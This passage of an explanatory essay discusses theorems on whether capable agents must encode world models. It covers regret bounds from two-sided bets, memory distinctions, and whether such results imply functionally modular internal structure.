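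*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents can't fully observe. Randomness makes the estimates less accurate. It also requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two commitments by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best success rate, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

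The extension to hidden states depends heavily on how the goals are defined. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and have no time limit. The best strategy for the goals in the proof is to choose the more likely commitment and then move at random. Cifuentes points out that the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

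Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough. In the door example, the robot would choose between a run of successful pushes and a run of failed ones. With these goals, the error for an agent that does not act at random shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

### Average performance and two-way bets

Real systems usually have some tasks at which they fail badly, so a theorem about average performance is more useful than one about the worst case. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several by reducing prediction to bets with two sides. If one side wins with probability u, the other wins with probability 1 − u. The margin m is the distance between u and one half, and w is the probability that the agent chooses the wrong side. Normalised regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses, and it equals

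δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

In a bet with a margin of 0.25, the better side wins 75 per cent of the time and the worse side 25 per cent. An agent with a normalised regret of 0.05 wins with probability 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125, which is 0.0375 below the best possible. Choosing the worse side lowers the probability of winning by 0.5, so the agent must choose that side with probability 0.0375/0.5 = 0.075. The formula gives the same answer, since 4m/(1 + 2m) is two-thirds and 0.05 divided by two-thirds is 0.075.

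The same regret restricts the agent much less when the margin is small:

| Better side wins with probability | Margin | Probability of the wrong choice at a regret of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.053 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

At a margin of 0.01, even an agent that always made the wrong choice would have a regret below 0.05. Low regret is therefore weak evidence about how an agent predicts events that are close to a coin toss.

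When the agent sees the full state, Nayebi uses bets like those about the door to recover the world model from average regret. With 10,000 attempts per goal, an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.25 separating informative from uninformative bets, the average error is at most about 0.03.

When the agent doesn't see the full state, even bets are not enough to estimate an event's probability, because the agent should bet on the event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Instead, the agent can be offered a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance shows where the agent switches, which gives an estimate of the event's probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error in this estimate is at most 0.15.

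To keep regret low, an agent also has to remember some differences between histories. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets on the same event, each with a margin of at least 0.25. If both leave the agent's memory in the same state, it must choose each bet with the same probability after both. The probabilities of a wrong choice then add up to 1, and the average regret over the two histories is at least one-third. An agent with low regret therefore can't have the same memory state for both histories in many such pairs.

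### What tasks in separate blocks select for

Nayebi draws a corollary about modularity from this memory result. Suppose the bets fall into separate blocks, such as weather and traffic, and a share p<sub>i</sub> of them belongs to block i. Draw a pair of histories and a bet from that block. Let q<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the agent's memory is the same after both histories although they call for opposite choices, each with a margin of at least γ. If the average regret over all blocks is δ, then

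q<sub>i</sub> ≤ 2δ / (p<sub>i</sub>c), where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

With two equal blocks, a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.01, q<sub>i</sub> is at most 0.06. As regret approaches zero, the memory must preserve nearly all the distinctions each block requires. Nayebi calls this informational modularity.

The corollary assumes that the agent's choices depend on the past only through its memory, that the two histories in a pair end with the same observation, and that the regret is an average over the same pairs and bets. It is informative only if a block contains enough pairs that call for opposite choices with a clear margin. It does not constrain rare blocks, because for a block with 1 per cent of the bets, the limit in the example becomes 3, and a probability is never above 1.

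The corollary does not require the memory to store different blocks' information in different places. The formula depends on the memory only through which histories leave it in the same state, so a one-to-one relabelling of the states does not affect the formula. Suppose an agent has to remember one yes-or-no fact about the weather and one about traffic. It could use two switches or a single dial with four positions in any order, and both would satisfy the corollary equally well. Disabling one switch would erase only one fact, while disabling the dial would erase both, so only the agent with switches would be functionally modular.

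The proof doesn't depend much on the separation between blocks either. The overall regret is a weighted average of the regrets in the blocks, so if it is low, no block with a large share of the bets can have a high regret. The memory result then applies to each block separately. The same reasoning would hold if the blocks overlapped, or if every block depended on the same remembered fact, which would leave nothing to divide between them.

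In another corollary, Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same bets must have equivalent memories, provided that neither keeps unnecessary distinctions. But "equivalent" again allows relabelling, so one agent could have the switches and the other the dial. Nayebi nevertheless expects "modular specialization" to emerge in capable systems, which the theorems do not support if it means parts that one could disable separately.

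### From a recoverable model to separate parts

The theorems about world models leave the same gap. Richens and Everitt describe a robust agent's decision rule as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that one can work out the model from the rule. An agent could store the umbrella example backwards, as P(umbrella) and P(rain | umbrella), with a note that rain causes umbrellas. It could use Bayes' rule to calculate P(umbrella | rain) when needed, and so make the best choice after any shift it knew about. Its choices would reveal the correct causal model. Yet if the climate changed and the agent had to learn the new probabilities from data, it would have to change all three of its stored numbers instead of one.

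The theorem can't rule this agent out, because it concerns agents that know which shift has occurred and respond without retraining. Richens and Everitt compare them to a doctor who must make good decisions, without experimenting first, on a new ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. Step 5 of the causal argument, however, is about how much an agent must relearn, which depends on how it stores what it knows.

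Richens and colleagues similarly concede that their theorem shows a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their method needs only the agent's choices, which they present as an advantage because it works even when nobody can inspect the network. For the same reason, the method can't distinguish a network that has learned addition twice from one with a single shared adder.

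As Nayebi emphasises, performing well also requires no structure beyond what the tasks test. This fits the findings that the Othello networks confused different boards that had the same legal moves, and that the orbit model failed to predict forces.

The theorems also don't generally recover counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi gives an example with two possible machines, each with two buttons and a light controlled by a hidden coin toss. In the first machine both buttons have the same effect, but in the second, one button is ordinary and the other reverses the result. Either button turns the light on half the time in both machines, so no experiment on single presses can distinguish them. But if the agent presses the ordinary button and the light comes on, the other button would also have turned it on in the first machine but not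 in the second. This matters less for the six-step argument, which defines a mechanism by the probabilities it produces, because those are the same in both machines.

We can infer that a competent model has modules only if solutions without modules are worse in some way that affects training or selection. Clune and colleagues created such a disadvantage by selecting for few connections, and Qian and colleagues did so by using noise that grew with a unit's activity. Requiring an agent to adapt from very few examples might do the same, because the agent with the backwards umbrella model would then perform worse as a result of how it stored its knowledge.
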